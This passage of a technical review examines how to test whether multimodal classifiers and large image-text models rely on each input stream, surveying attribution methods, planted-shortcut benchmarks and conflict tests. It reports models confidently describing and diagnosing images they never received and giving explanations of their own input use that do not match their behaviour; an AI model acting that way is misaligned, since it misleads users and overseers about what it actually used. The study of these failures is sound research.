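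For each reference, CMA runs the classifier on four combinations: the original image and text, the original image with the edited text, the edited image with the original text, and both edited. It calculates the two main effects and the interaction from the log-odds of the originally predicted class, then averages each over the references. These are the quantities in the four-run table for the fault detectors, except that realistic edited inputs replace the zeros. CMA needs only the classifier's scores, not its gradients or weights, but generating the edits takes 45 to 71 seconds per input on one graphics processor.

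Choosing references that change the prediction can hide an interaction. Suppose the AND fault detector raises an alarm above 1, and the smallest edit that stops the alarm removes the knock but leaves the crack. The image is then the same in all four runs, so its main effect and the interaction are both zero, and the recording's main effect is 2. Another edit might remove only the crack. Averaging over these two references gives each stream a main effect of 1 and an interaction of zero, as for the additive detector. CMA allows edits to both streams but doesn't require them, so this could happen in practice.

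The output scale can also have the opposite effect and create an interaction. For example, a classifier might identify a digit in the image and a number in the text separately, then multiply their probabilities. If each stream gives its part of the original answer a probability of 99% before editing and 1% after, the log-odds of the full answer are 3.9 with both originals, −4.6 with one and −9.2 with neither, which gives an interaction of +3.9. The streams interact on this scale only because CMA compares one answer with all the others together.

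### Why one classifier isn't enough

Hasić and colleagues paired coloured handwritten digits with text records containing a number. They chose the digit and the number independently, with all 100 combinations equally common. One classifier had to predict the digit, another the number, and a third both. Each classifier consisted of Gemma-3-4B, a pretrained model for images and text, with a small trained network on top.

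The digit classifier was right for 95.4% of test inputs and the number classifier for all of them. Because the digit and the number are independent, a classifier using the wrong stream would be right only about 10% of the time, so the first classifier must rely on the image and the second on the text.

A method scores a hit if it gives the larger share to the correct stream. The table shows each method's hit rate for 100 inputs per classifier, averaged over three repetitions, and the average share it gave the image.

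| Method | Hits, image classifier | Hits, text classifier | Image share, image classifier | Image share, text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 94.3% | 12.0% | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| KernelSHAP | 99.7% | 40.0% | 63.1% | 51.6% |
| MM-SHAP | 28.0% | 97.0% | 45.0% | 35.4% |
| EAGLE | 67.7% | 93.7% | 55.9% | 30.7% |
| MultiViz | 57.3% | 100% | 51.7% | 26.5% |
| InterSHAP | 100% | 100% | 91.2% | 2.0% |
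| CMA | 100% | 100% | 87.7% | 4.8% |

KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from runs on masked inputs, and EAGLE searches for the image regions that are sufficient and necessary for an output.

Input times gradient scores very high on the image classifier, but mostly because it has a fixed preference for the image. Its average across the image and text classifiers is 53%, close to the 50% that a method would get by always answering "image" (100% on the image classifier and 0% on the text classifier). A test that used only the image classifier would not reveal this preference. MM-SHAP, which adds up absolute Shapley values, favors the text instead and averages 62.5%.

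Every method gives the image a larger share in the image classifier than in the text classifier, although the difference is only about 7 percentage points for input times gradient and 10 for MM-SHAP. Comparing two classifiers could therefore reveal a change in reliance even when the shares for either one are misleading.

The success of InterSHAP and CMA is less surprising than it looks in the table, because both methods replace whole input streams and run the network on the result. A stream can have a nonzero main effect in these runs only if the output responds to it. The 4.9% that CMA assigned to the text in the image classifier may therefore be a small but real response rather than an error, since the image can be dominant even if the text has some effect.

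SHAPE, the accuracy-based method of Hu and colleagues, gave 87.8% to the interaction in the image classifier. This could happen if the classifier fails when the text is missing, even though the content of the text doesn't matter. For the text classifier, SHAPE gave 91.6% to the text.

These hit rates show how well a method identifies the dominant stream, not whether it describes how the streams combine. The third classifier needed both streams, but the study doesn't report a hit rate for it. The researchers were testing their own method on tasks they designed, so an independent comparison would be useful. Still, their results don't show CMA beating InterSHAP at identifying the dominant stream.

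### Planted shortcuts

CMA's main advantage over InterSHAP is that its edits can show which part of a stream changed the prediction. To test this, Hasić and colleagues planted shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label but aren't proper evidence for it. In a new digit task, a 3-by-3-pixel mark in the corner indicated the digit 0 in 2% of inputs, and a line beginning "Site:" revealed the digit in another 2%. In the chest X-ray dataset OpenI, a hospital marker burned into the image indicated an abnormal result in 6% of studies.

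Hasić and colleagues then checked that the classifiers had learned these shortcuts by giving them inputs with contradictory evidence. The classifiers followed the corner mark in 83% of cases, the site line in 77% and the hospital marker in 97%. The researchers used only these cases, so they knew what had determined each prediction.

The hospital marker raised the image's average share from 18.8% to 77.7%. CMA compares each input's signed main effects and interaction with those of a reference group and flags unusual combinations. At the main threshold, it flagged every image shortcut and 73.8% of the text shortcuts, with no false alarms. But the test used at most 15 digit inputs and 10 X-ray inputs of each kind. With no false alarms among 10 inputs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 26%.

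The table compares how well four of the methods separate shortcut cases from others (AUC, where 0.5 is chance) and how much the regions they identify overlap the planted image shortcut (from 0 to 1).

| Method | Detection, digits | Detection, X-rays | Overlap, digits | Overlap, X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SHAP | 0.438 | 0.360 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| MultiViz | 0.681 | 0.675 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| InterSHAP | 0.985 | 1.000 | not available | not available |
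| CMA | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.97 | 0.84 |

CMA and InterSHAP detect the shortcuts equally well, but only CMA locates them. In one case, a classifier misclassified a 7 with the corner mark as a 0. Removing the mark changed the answer to 7, while editing only the text left it at 0. This is good evidence that the mark caused the error, and it doesn't depend on how CMA divides credit.

The detection results may not hold for common shortcuts. CMA measures how unusual an input is by its distance to the 25th-nearest member of the reference group, and the group contained only four examples of each shortcut. If a shortcut affected a large part of the group, inputs that followed it would have many close neighbours and look normal. Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that common shortcuts may go undetected.

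Another experiment by Hasić and colleagues provides less evidence than its graph suggests. They gradually removed the content of one stream, and its share fell to zero while the other's rose to 100%. But once a stream is completely blank, it is the same in all four runs, so the calculation always gives the other stream 100%, even if the network barely uses it. They acknowledge this, and describe the curves as showing sensitivity to corruption rather than faithfulness.

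When CMA was applied to a commercial model, Qwen3.8 Omni Flash, on 47 dermatology cases, the average text share rose from 29.8% for the shortest descriptions to 52.7% for the longest. Nobody knows the right shares for this model, so the result shows that CMA can run on a commercial model but not that the shares it reports are correct.

### Logic gates with irrelevant inputs

Some known-answer tasks can only be solved by combining inputs. In the dot-product task that Hessel and Lee used to check EMAP, an additive model did little better than guessing. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (Schwenke and Atzmueller, 2025) tested attribution methods on a larger family of such tasks, called ANDOR. The datasets use AND, OR and exclusive-or gates, alone or combined, and include inputs that have no effect on the label. The inputs are single numbers rather than whole recordings or images, but the same logic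 applies to two streams.

The datasets are small enough to include every possible combination of inputs. In their main analysis, Schwenke and Atzmueller used only the networks that were right on every combination kept out of training, about three-quarters of the total. A network that meets this standard very likely follows the planted rule. They tested 14 methods on convolutional networks and transformers, across 21 datasets.

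They counted an error when a method scored an input needed for the answer below the highest-scoring irrelevant input. They also built two simple classifiers from the scores to measure how much information about the answer the scores contained. One used the average score of each input value, and the other used averages for pairs of values. The table shows six of the methods.

| Method | Errors | Accuracy from single values | Accuracy from pairs |
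|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 26% | 50% | 63% |
| Feature permutation | 35% | 58% | 64% |
| KernelSHAP | 45% | 51% | 67% |
| Grad-CAM | 46% | 67% | 75% |
| Attention weights | 48% | 60% | 76% |
| SHAP-IQ | 52% | 53% | 61% |

SHAP-IQ estimates Shapley-type interactions, and feature permutation shuffles one input at a time. No method reliably ranked all the needed inputs above the irrelevant ones in any type of dataset, and exclusive-or gates were generally the hardest. Integrated gradients had the fewest errors of the 14 methods, but it can give both inputs of an exclusive-or a score of zero when both are on. An irrelevant input also scores zero, so any noise could rank it above the two needed inputs.

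Pairs gave higher accuracy than single values for all 14 methods, including those that produce only one score per input. For those methods, the pair classifier uses the average score of one input when another has a particular value. This average can reveal an exclusive-or that disappears when the scores are averaged over all the other inputs.

These error rates can count correct attributions as mistakes. Even if a network always chooses the right class, its numerical output can shift slightly with an irrelevant input, and a correct method would report that shift. Schwenke and Atzmueller recognise this limitation. The test is also strict, because one noisy score among several irrelevant inputs is enough to cause an error.

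### An exclusive-or between gene sequences

Another approach is to build a network with a separate component for each interaction. *Interpretable Tensor Fusion* (Varshneya, Ledent and colleagues, 2024) proposes InTense, a network that has one component for each stream and others for products of streams. InTense calculates a relevance score for each component from the size of that component's weights, without applying an attribution method afterwards.

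The test used three streams of random letters resembling gene sequences. The label was 1 if a particular short sequence appeared in exactly one of the first two streams, and the third stream contained no information. A correct method should therefore assign all the relevance to the interaction of the first two. InTense gave that interaction a high score and the other components low scores. MultiRoute, an earlier method, concentrated its scores on the interaction of all three streams.

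An early version of InTense made the same mistake, because a product can reproduce simpler terms. Suppose two streams have the representations (1, u) and (1, v). Their products include 1 × u and 1 × v, so the product component can compute the additive function u + v. Training may favour this, since InTense penalises the size of each component's weights. The penalty is 1 + 1 = 2 if the two weights are in separate components, but √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41, if both are in the product component.

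Varshneya and colleagues solve this for two streams by subtracting each representation's average before multiplying, which turns a constant 1 into 0. With three streams, this can still fail. If the second and third representations are always equal, and each is +1 or −1, their product is always 1, so the three-way product just reproduces the first stream. Varshneya and colleagues therefore also correct for the average products of groups of streams in the final version of InTense, and prove that this prevents a higher-order component from reproducing lower-order ones.

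MultiRoute's score may have been partly right about its own network. The network could have computed the exclusive-or of the first two streams inside its three-way component, using a constant from the third. The score would then be right about which component was active but misleading about whether the third stream's content mattered. Replacing the third stream and checking whether the output changed would show whether it did. The evidence for InTense is also limited, because its own developers made this comparison and used a single artificial dataset.

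### Planted couplings in time series

Abdelmalak, Putzke and colleagues (2026), in *MixBench-TS*, planted relations between channels to test measures of the data rather than explanations of a trained network. In their September 2026 study, they generated six datasets with four channels each and 20,000 time steps. In one of them, the target at time t was

√0.6 × u(t) + √0.4 × c₁(t − 6) × c₂(t − 6)

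where u is the target's own independent signal and c₁ and c₂ are two other channels. All the parts have an average of about 0 and a variance of about 1, so the product accounts for 40% of the target's variance. An additive function of c₁ and c₂ cannot predict the product, because knowing one source leaves the product's average at zero.

The paper compares four measures. Granger causality tests whether a source's past improves a linear forecast based on the target's own past. Transfer entropy extends this idea to nonlinear relations. Lagged mutual information measures any statistical dependence between a source and the target at a later time. The paper's own measure, the CD gain, is the percentage by which a network's error falls when it can mix channels.

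| Measure | Result for the product | Datasets correct |
|---|---|---|
| Lagged mutual information | Found both sources at the right delay | 6 of 6 |
| CD gain | Mixing helped, by 5.2 percentage points more than with unrelated channels | 6 of 6 |
| Transfer entropy | Found both sources at the right delay | 5 of 6 |
| Granger causality | Barely detected the first source and missed the second | 3 of 6 |

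Lagged mutual information can find the sources one at a time because each source affects the target's spread, though not its average. When c₁ is 0, the product is 0 and the target's variance is 0.6. When c₁ is 2, the variance is 0.6 + 0.4 × 2² = 2.2. Lagged mutual information detects this difference, while the linear forecasts behind Granger causality depend on the average.

None of the four measures identifies the multiplication. Mutual information and transfer entropy test one source at a time, so they show which channels are related to the target but not whether their effects combine. A positive CD gain shows that mixing channels improves the forecast, but additive mixing can also produce a gain. The gain was 25.8 points in a dataset where a single channel added 40% of the target's variance. We can attribute the gain in the product dataset to an interaction only because we know how Abdelmalak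 and colleagues generated the data.

The difference between 25.8 and 5.2 points also suggests that the product was much harder for the network to learn than the sum, though the two figures cover different forecast lengths. A small CD gain could therefore mean either that the channels are barely related or that this network did not use the relation.

Abdelmalak and colleagues then measured the CD gain on ten standard forecasting datasets. Mixing channels made the network's forecasts worse on all ten, with a median gain of −4.9%. They also assembled a new benchmark of ten real datasets selected for having a positive gain, where the median was +1.7%. On the standard Electricity data, 61% of channel pairs were more strongly related after a delay than at the same moment, yet the gain was −5.1%. In the study by Choi and colleagues, iTransformer relied heavily on the other channels in the same dataset.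 These results come from different networks, but they suggest that a network can depend on channels that don't improve its forecasts.

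## Do large models that read images and text use both?

The largest models that read images and text have no planted rule, and outsiders usually can't inspect the weights of the commercial ones. Researchers therefore remove, replace or contradict an input and compare the answers. Several 2026 studies found that such models do surprisingly well on questions about images they never received, but most of this evidence doesn't show that the models ignore images they do receive.

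### An answerable question and an ignored image

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions about X-rays correctly with the images and 70 without them. The text was enough for many of the questions, though some of the 70 correct answers may have been lucky guesses. We can't tell from these scores how the model reached 80. With the images available, it may have answered from the text, the images or both. Like the OR fault detector, it may also respond to an image only when the text isn't enough.

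A model can sometimes answer a question without its image, depending on the question and what the model already knows, but it may still use the image when given one. Testing whether it ignored the image therefore requires changing what the image shows. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, an audit of nine systems, recommends this kind of test over saliency maps, which don't establish that an answer depends on the image. EMAP, which has been applied to LXMERT on VQA2, also varies the images, but it needs numerical outputs that some commercial models don't provide.

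Concern about reliance on text is older than today's models. *Multimodal foundation models exploit text to make medical image predictions* (Buckley, Diao and colleagues, 2026) appeared in *Nature Communications* in June, but was first released as a preprint in November 2023.

### Answers about missing images

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images, such as which type of fracture is visible in an X-ray, and gave them to models without any image. They counted a "mirage" when a model described the missing image without expressing uncertainty. All the models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, did this more than 60% of the time on average. Adding instructions of the kind common in benchmark tests raised the rate to 90–100% for most models.

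For each of five kinds of medical image, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro 200 times to describe and diagnose an image that was missing. Diagnoses of disease outnumbered normal findings and refusals combined, and common diagnoses included heart attack and melanoma. A failed upload could therefore lead to a confident diagnosis. A fluent description is also poor evidence that a model has used an image, since the model can produce such a description without one.

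The team then tested four models on six benchmarks, with and without the images. The models were not told when an image was missing. Without the images, they kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. The table shows results for three models on three of the benchmarks. The accuracy without images was calculated from the paper's counts of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | With images, filtered questions |
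|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 22.1% |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 41.1% |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 39.1% |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 67.1% |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 68.2% |
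| | Gemini-3-Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 72.8% |

The share of accuracy that a model keeps without images includes lucky guesses. On yes/no questions, a model that is 80% accurate with images and guesses at random without them would keep 50/80, or 63%, of its accuracy. GPT-5.1 kept 71% of its accuracy on MicroVQA, but it kept 57% if we subtract the 20% expected from guessing among five options from both scores.

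Adding the images also clearly made a difference, raising accuracy by 17 to 40 percentage points in every row. In the counts printed by Asadi and colleagues, Gemini-3-Pro gained about 37 points on MicroVQA from a base of 32, and 40 points on MedXpertQA-MM from a base of 38. Their statement that accuracy without images was always greater than the gain from adding them is therefore wrong for this model.

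For the last column, a filter called B-Clean removed every question that at least one of the three models answered correctly without the image. This cut about three-quarters of each benchmark, but lucky guesses could account for much of that. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on about 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³).

On the 240 MicroVQA questions that remained, GPT-5.1 scored below the 20% expected from guessing, even with the images. The text may have led it to the same wrong answers as before, which would suggest that it gave the images too little weight. But the filter is also more likely to keep questions that are very hard or have a wrong official answer. Comparing each answer with and without the image would help separate these explanations.

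The clearest evidence that questions can be answered without images comes from Asadi and colleagues, who trained a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on questions about chest X-rays. On a held-out test set, it beat all the large multimodal models and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. The questions must therefore contain patterns that reveal the answers, but this experiment can't show how the other models used the X-rays they received. Asadi and colleagues likewise "do not claim that models never use images".

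### How many benchmark questions need the image?

*MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks. Five smaller models, including GPT-5-Mini and Claude-Haiku-4.5, answered each question eight times from the text alone. The researchers removed yes/no questions with average accuracy above 80% and other questions with average accuracy above 50%, a total of 9,465 questions (40.7%). Average accuracy without the images was 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, a set of university-level questions.

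The filter can remove questions whose text contains no clue to the answer if the models all guess the same way. For example, if all five models answer "yes" whenever they lack an image, they are right every time on questions whose answer is "yes", so the filter removes all of those questions. Repeating each question eight times doesn't help, because the models repeat the same guess. The filter might also keep some questions that larger models could answer from the text alone.

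Yuan and colleagues also removed questions that almost every model answered correctly and questions with faulty answers or scoring, which left 7,262. The average score of 27 models fell by 20.3%, but their ranking barely changed (its correlation with the original was 0.98). Text-only solutions may therefore inflate scores without changing which model looks best. B-Clean did change the ranking on two of three benchmarks, but that comparison included only three models.

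MMGist gave the five models no images in that test, so its 40.7% is the share of questions that could be answered without them, not the share on which models ignored an image.

### Do models use all the images they are given?

The same distinction applies when a question comes with several images. *ASTERISM* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined 32,688 such questions from 19 benchmarks. Two large models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, judged most of them, and a person settled disagreements. One image was enough to answer 21.2% of the questions, and the text alone was enough for another 3.0%.

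Cho and colleagues then tested 23 openly available models with no images visible, one image visible or all of them visible. They turned hidden images grey but kept their number, order and size, so that only the content changed. For each model they calculated

ρ = (accuracy with one image − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with all images − accuracy with none)

If accuracy is 40% with no images, 50% with one and 60% with all, ρ is 0.5, because one image provides half of the gain. The median ρ was 0.78 on questions that the audit had removed as answerable from one image or the text, and 0.18 on those it had kept. When the hidden images were replaced with unrelated pictures instead of grey ones, the medians were 0.65 and 0.14, so the difference between the two sets of questions doesn't depend on using grey images.

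These ratios confirm that the removed questions mostly don't need several images. The low ratio on the other questions is harder to interpret, because Cho and colleagues average over which image is visible. If one of four images contains the whole answer, showing only that image gives the full gain, but the average also includes the three images that give none, so ρ is about 0.25. A low ratio can therefore mean either that the model combined images or that it found the one containing the answer.

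Wrong answers are more informative about how models treat the images they receive. On questions that need several images, Cho and colleagues checked whether a model's wrong answer with all images visible matched an answer it had given from a single image. It did in 84.6% of cases for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 81.1% for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking and 75.4% for Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 46–53% for a wrong option chosen at random. Some of these matches could come from the text of the question. Excluding wrong answers that the model also gave with no images visible reduced the match to 66–69%, still well above the 46–52% expected by chance.

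This is evidence that models often follow one image when they need several, at least when they answer wrongly. It doesn't prove that they ignore the others, because a model could use every image and still give one too much weight.

A training experiment suggests that the models were not using some of the available evidence. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a correct answer the same reward whether the model used one image or several. Cho and colleagues instead gave more weight to the parts of an answer that were more likely given all the images than given the best single image. This raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 40.7 to 46.7, while ordinary reinforcement learning on the same data raised it to 41.7. The advantage over ordinary training was 5.0 points larger when the model saw all the images than when it saw one, as we would expect if it had learned to use more of them.

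On a set of 400 especially hard questions, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.9, Gemini 3.8 Flash 64.1 and GPT-6-Astra 62.8. The masking tests covered only openly available models, so we don't know whether these commercial models fail because they rely on a single image.

### When the inputs disagree

When an image and a prompt contradict each other, a model's answer can show which one determined it. *V-FAT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) paired unusual images with prompts that falsely described them as normal. In the multiple-choice version, Gemini-3-Flash chose what the image showed in 95.4% of cases, GPT-5.1 in 77.2% and Seed 1.6 in 50.7%. A high score is hard to reach by relying on general knowledge or trusting the prompt, since both point to the wrong answer. But a model that always rejected the prompt's claim could also do well without using the image. Including prompts that describe the image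 correctly would rule this out.

In *Words Speak Louder?*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) collected 620 video clips in which the speaker's words suggest the wrong sentiment, often because of sarcasm, and asked models whether the speaker's sentiment was positive or negative. Models that had not been trained on the task were right on at most 32.7% of the clips. A text-only model was right on 5.5%, so reversing all its answers would give 94.4% without any sound or video. The reversed answers were right on only 0.7% of another 280 clips, in which the words were accurate but a facial expression or gesture was misleading. A test therefore needs both kinds of clip.

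It is more informative to give the same model the same clip twice, as Wang and colleagues did, first as muted video and then with the transcript added. Adding the transcript reduced accuracy on the 620 clips by 47.9 percentage points for Qwen2.5-VL, 46.1 for InternVL3 and 53.1 for LLaVA-OneVision. The models could evidently get the right answer from many of the muted videos, but changed it when given the words. The drop would probably be much smaller on ordinary clips, because the researchers chose these clips for their misleading words.

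A model whose answer follows the words may still have used the video. Suppose an additive network gives the speaker's expression in the video +1 and the words −2, and answers "positive" if the total is above zero. The total is −1, so the answer follows the words, but without the video the total would have been −2. A conflict test shows which input the answer followed on that sample. To measure the other input's effect, we need the model's numerical outputs or several versions of the conflict at different strengths.

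### Corrupted video, sound and text

The *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* adds sound as a third stream. Each sample starts with a video, an audio recording and a text about the same thing, such as a barking dog. The researchers then replace none, some or all of the streams with material about something else, which gives eight combinations. The model has to answer a factual question about the original subject or choose an option to abstain.

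The table shows the accuracy of two of the ten models on the synthetic samples.

| Streams left intact | Gemini 2.0 | VideoLLaMA2 |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 89.8% | 91.0% |
| Video and text | 90.2% | 89.4% |
| Audio and text | 82.4% | 83.9% |
| Video and audio | 62.0% | 78.0% |
| Text only | 80.0% | 78.8% |
| Video only | 65.5% | 74.5% |
| Audio only | 10.2% | 51.4% |
| None | 81.8% | 16.1% |

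The researchers calculate Shapley values from these accuracies. Gemini 2.0 has values of 0.25 for text, 0.07 for video and −0.24 for audio. VideoLLaMA2 has 0.33 for text, 0.28 for video and 0.14 for audio. Audio has a negative value in seven of the ten models, and the researchers call it "actively detrimental" in most of them.

The negative values have a less dramatic explanation. When all three streams are corrupted, the right response is nearly always to abstain, and Gemini 2.0 usually does. When only the audio is intact, the right response is usually to answer the question. The change in accuracy from restoring the audio alone therefore compares two different tasks. In percentage points, the audio's Shapley value for Gemini 2.0 is

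⅓(10.2 − 81.8) + ⅙(62.0 − 65.5) + ⅙(82.4 − 80.0) + ⅓(89.8 − 90.2) = −24.2

The first term contributes −23.9 of the total. VideoLLaMA2 rarely abstains, so it scores badly when everything is corrupted, and this makes its audio look helpful. If we instead counted how often Gemini 2.0 chose the answer for the original subject in each of the eight conditions, the fully corrupted condition would score at most 18.6%, because Gemini abstained in 81.4% of those cases. The audio's Shapley value would then be between about −0.03 and +0.03, which suggests that audio contributes little rather than doing much harm.

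Corrupting a stream also tests something different from removing it. A model given only the audio would just have to recognise a bark. If the video and text are corrupted instead of removed, the video may show a guitar and the text may describe thunder, so the model also has to determine which of the three inputs fits the answer options. Corruption avoids the problem of models inventing a missing input, but the results then depend on how the model handles conflicting inputs.

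Results from corrupting a single stream are easier to interpret, because the model should still answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 19.5 percentage points when the text was corrupted, 6.1 for video and 0.7 for audio. People recognised the subject about equally well from each stream (93–95%), so unclear recordings alone don't explain the difference. The researchers acknowledge that the text may still have been a richer source for the models.

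### Can a model explain which inputs it uses?

The simplest way to find out which input a model used would be to ask it. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) tested whether such answers match the model's behaviour in GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and eight openly available Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models.

In the first test, the model receives both inputs, gives its answer, and states what it would have answered from each input alone. The researchers then run it on each input separately. If only the text reproduces the joint answer, they classify the text as sufficient. If each input reproduces it, either was enough, and if neither does, the model needed both. They apply this rule to both the stated and the actual single-input answers. The results below are for a task of naming a film's genres from its plot summary and poster.

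| Enough to reproduce the joint answer | According to the model | When tested |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 48.8% | 25.5% |
| Image alone | 8.3% | 16.9% |
| Either one | 28.6% | 19.6% |
| Neither alone | 14.3% | 38.0% |

Models needed both inputs far more often than their explanations indicated. In two mathematical tasks, the image and the text contained the same information, so a perfect solver could use either. According to the models' explanations, either input was enough in 92.6% and 88.3% of cases, but this was true of their behaviour in only 80.9% and 54.6%. The explanations matched the task more closely than the models' own ability to read a graph or a formula.

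Needing both inputs to reproduce an answer doesn't prove that they interact, as the additive fault detector with an alarm threshold showed.

The second test starts with one input missing. The model answers, predicts what it would answer with the missing input restored, and states whether the available evidence is enough. The table shows the median share of answers that changed, over ten models and both choices of missing input.

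| Task | Predicted to change | Actually changed |
|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 9.6% | 70.1% |
| Whether a function is even or odd | 0.0% | 7.4% |
| Maximum flow through a network | 0.0% | 34.4% |
| Driving questions from several cameras | 1.8% | 28.7% |

In 78 of 80 combinations of model, task and missing input, more answers changed than the model predicted. In the other two, no answers changed. Models were often right when they described their evidence as insufficient, but they rarely did so. For film genres, the median model flagged 13.9% of the cases in which the missing input changed its answer.

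Some of the gap depends on how the researchers measured it. They counted an answer about genres as changed if a single genre was added or dropped, although a looser rule still gave 62.9%. They also told models in the prompt that repeating the current answer was normal if the missing input would add nothing. Removing that hint for two models raised the median predicted change from 10.3% to 32.0%. Asking for an explanation can itself alter an answer, but the gap remained when Javadov and colleagues used the same prompt before and after restoring the input. Most of the models ran without extended reasoning, but the gap was almost the same for two small models that could be retested with it.

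The explanations contained useful information about where the evidence was. For the driving questions, annotators had marked which camera views supported each answer, and the researchers divided the cameras into two groups. When a model's explanation identified one group as decisive, it was correct in 97.3% of cases. When the researchers instead inferred the decisive group from the model's answers when it was given each group alone, they were correct in 86.9% of cases. A model's explanation can therefore locate the relevant evidence correctly but be wrong about how the model's answer would change without it.

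## How should the claim be tested on a new network?

A newly trained network has no planted rule to compare the claim with, but an engineer can run the network on altered inputs and train other networks for comparison. The order of the steps matters because someone who has already seen the results can usually find an input replacement or an output scale that supports the claim.

1. State whether the claim concerns reliance or interaction, one decision or a dataset, and on which output scale.
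2. Choose the replacements for each stream, and write down which result would count against the claim.
3. Replace each stream alone, then all of them together, and calculate the interaction.
4. Compute attribution scores, and check whether they predict the effect of replacements that played no part in computing them.
5. Run the controls, including other reference inputs and repeated training.
6. Calculate an interval for each effect, and state the smallest effect that the test could have detected.

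### Settle the claim first

The claim "the detector uses sound and video together" is too vague to test. A testable version is that, on machines with both a knock and a crack, the interaction between recording and video averages at least 0.5 in the log-odds of a fault. An increase of 0.5 would raise the probability of a fault from 50% to 62%.

The claim needs to include the size of the interaction, because almost any network with hidden layers after fusion has some. Four runs of the same network give the interaction exactly, apart from rounding. A single value clearly different from zero therefore proves that the network isn't additive on the scale used to measure it, but the interaction may be far too small to matter.

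The result supports the claim if the whole 95% interval lies above the threshold of 0.5, and counts against it if the whole interval lies below. If the interval includes 0.5, the result is inconclusive. For a claim about a dataset, the engineer should also plan to report how many samples have a positive interaction and how many have a negative one, since the two can cancel in an average.

### Replace the streams singly and together

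Alavi and Williamson (2026), in *MERIT*, studied hearing-aid decoders that have to work out which of four talkers a person is listening to. The decoder receives the voices of all four talkers and up to five streams from the listener: brain signals (EEG), gaze, head motion and two streams from a camera. To test a stream, the researchers replace it with the same stream from another stretch of time and leave the voices and the right answer unchanged.

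Shuffling the EEG changed none of the choices made by a network with the architecture of an existing benchmark, which showed that the network didn't use the EEG at all. It was still right 49.9% of the time, when guessing would give 25%, because the recordings of attended talkers differed statistically from the others and it could pick them out from the voices alone. Shuffling the labels would have hidden the network's failure to use the EEG, because a decoder that uses only the voices would also fall to chance once the link between the voices and the answer was broken.

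After fixing the voices, Alavi and Williamson compared an EEG-only decoder with one that received all five streams. Accuracy rose from 69.2% to 81.7%. Shuffling all of a decoder's inputs lowered its accuracy by 39.7 percentage points with EEG alone and by 54.4 with all five streams, but the EEG's Shapley value fell from 39.7 to 22.2 points. They conclude that the extra streams let the decoder rely less on the brain.

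The Shapley values alone don't establish that. A stream's Shapley value also falls when another stream can replace it. If the OR fault detector received only the recording, the recording's value would be 2, and adding the image would halve it, even though the detector would respond to the recording alone as before. Accuracy also can't exceed 100%, which leaves less room for the EEG to add anything. Alavi and Williamson ran all 32 combinations of intact and shuffled streams. The results with only the EEG intact and with only the EEG shuffled would help to separate these explanations.

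### Circular tests

If someone calculates an occlusion score by replacing a stream with zeros, then checks the score by replacing the same stream with zeros again, the two will agree perfectly in every network because the check repeats the calculation.

Partly circular tests are harder to notice. Researchers often judge attributions by removing the highest-scoring features first and comparing the result with removing the lowest-scoring ones first. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) applied this test to gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion, replacing the removed features with zeros or random noise. If the occlusion method also replaces features with zeros to compute its scores, it has an advantage when the test uses zeros.

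Baer and colleagues used artificial signals of 150 time steps with one planted pattern, so they could also measure how well the scores located the pattern. The two measures often differed on which class had the better attributions. A network may use only part of a pattern, so we can't tell from this difference which measure is wrong, but it does show that passing the removal test doesn't guarantee finding the planted pattern.

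A better check tests the scores with a different kind of replacement from the one used to compute them. The engineer could compute scores with recordings of healthy machines as the reference, then remove the knock from each original recording and see whether the scores predict the change in the network's output. They should at least predict it more accurately than assuming the same average change for every recording.

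This check can also reveal an interaction that the scores don't show. A Shapley value includes only half of the interaction, so it predicts a drop of 1 for the additive, AND and OR detectors, but the actual drops are 1, 2 and 0.

Some other results follow from arithmetic and would be the same for any network. For example, the corruption curves for counterfactual modality attribution had to end at 100%. Similarly, Alavi and Williamson designed their decoder so that if the part that processes the EEG always gives the same output, all four talkers get equal scores and accuracy is exactly at chance. This is a sensible way to block a shortcut, but the chance result doesn't show what a trained decoder does.

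They also added their shuffle test to the training objective, but this didn't raise the EEG's credit. They consider that result the best evidence that the test measures something real. I think it is weak evidence, because a training objective can fail for many reasons, and they attribute part of this failure to a conflict with another training technique.

### Controls

| Control | Expected result | What it rules out |
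|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant stream: unrelated signals, added before training | Little or no effect when replaced | The method credits any stream it receives |
| Duplicated stream: a second copy of the recording | A clear effect when both copies are replaced | The test misses a stream that has a substitute |
| Additive twin: the same encoders, with a separate score for each stream | No interaction | The procedure or the output scale creates interactions |
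| XOR twin: the same design, trained on a planted exclusive-or | A large interaction | The method or the design can't register one |
| Randomised weights or labels | Different scores | The scores reflect only the input and the architecture |
| Other reference inputs | The same sign and a similar size | The result belongs to one reference |
| Repeated training runs | Similar results | The result belongs to one trained network |

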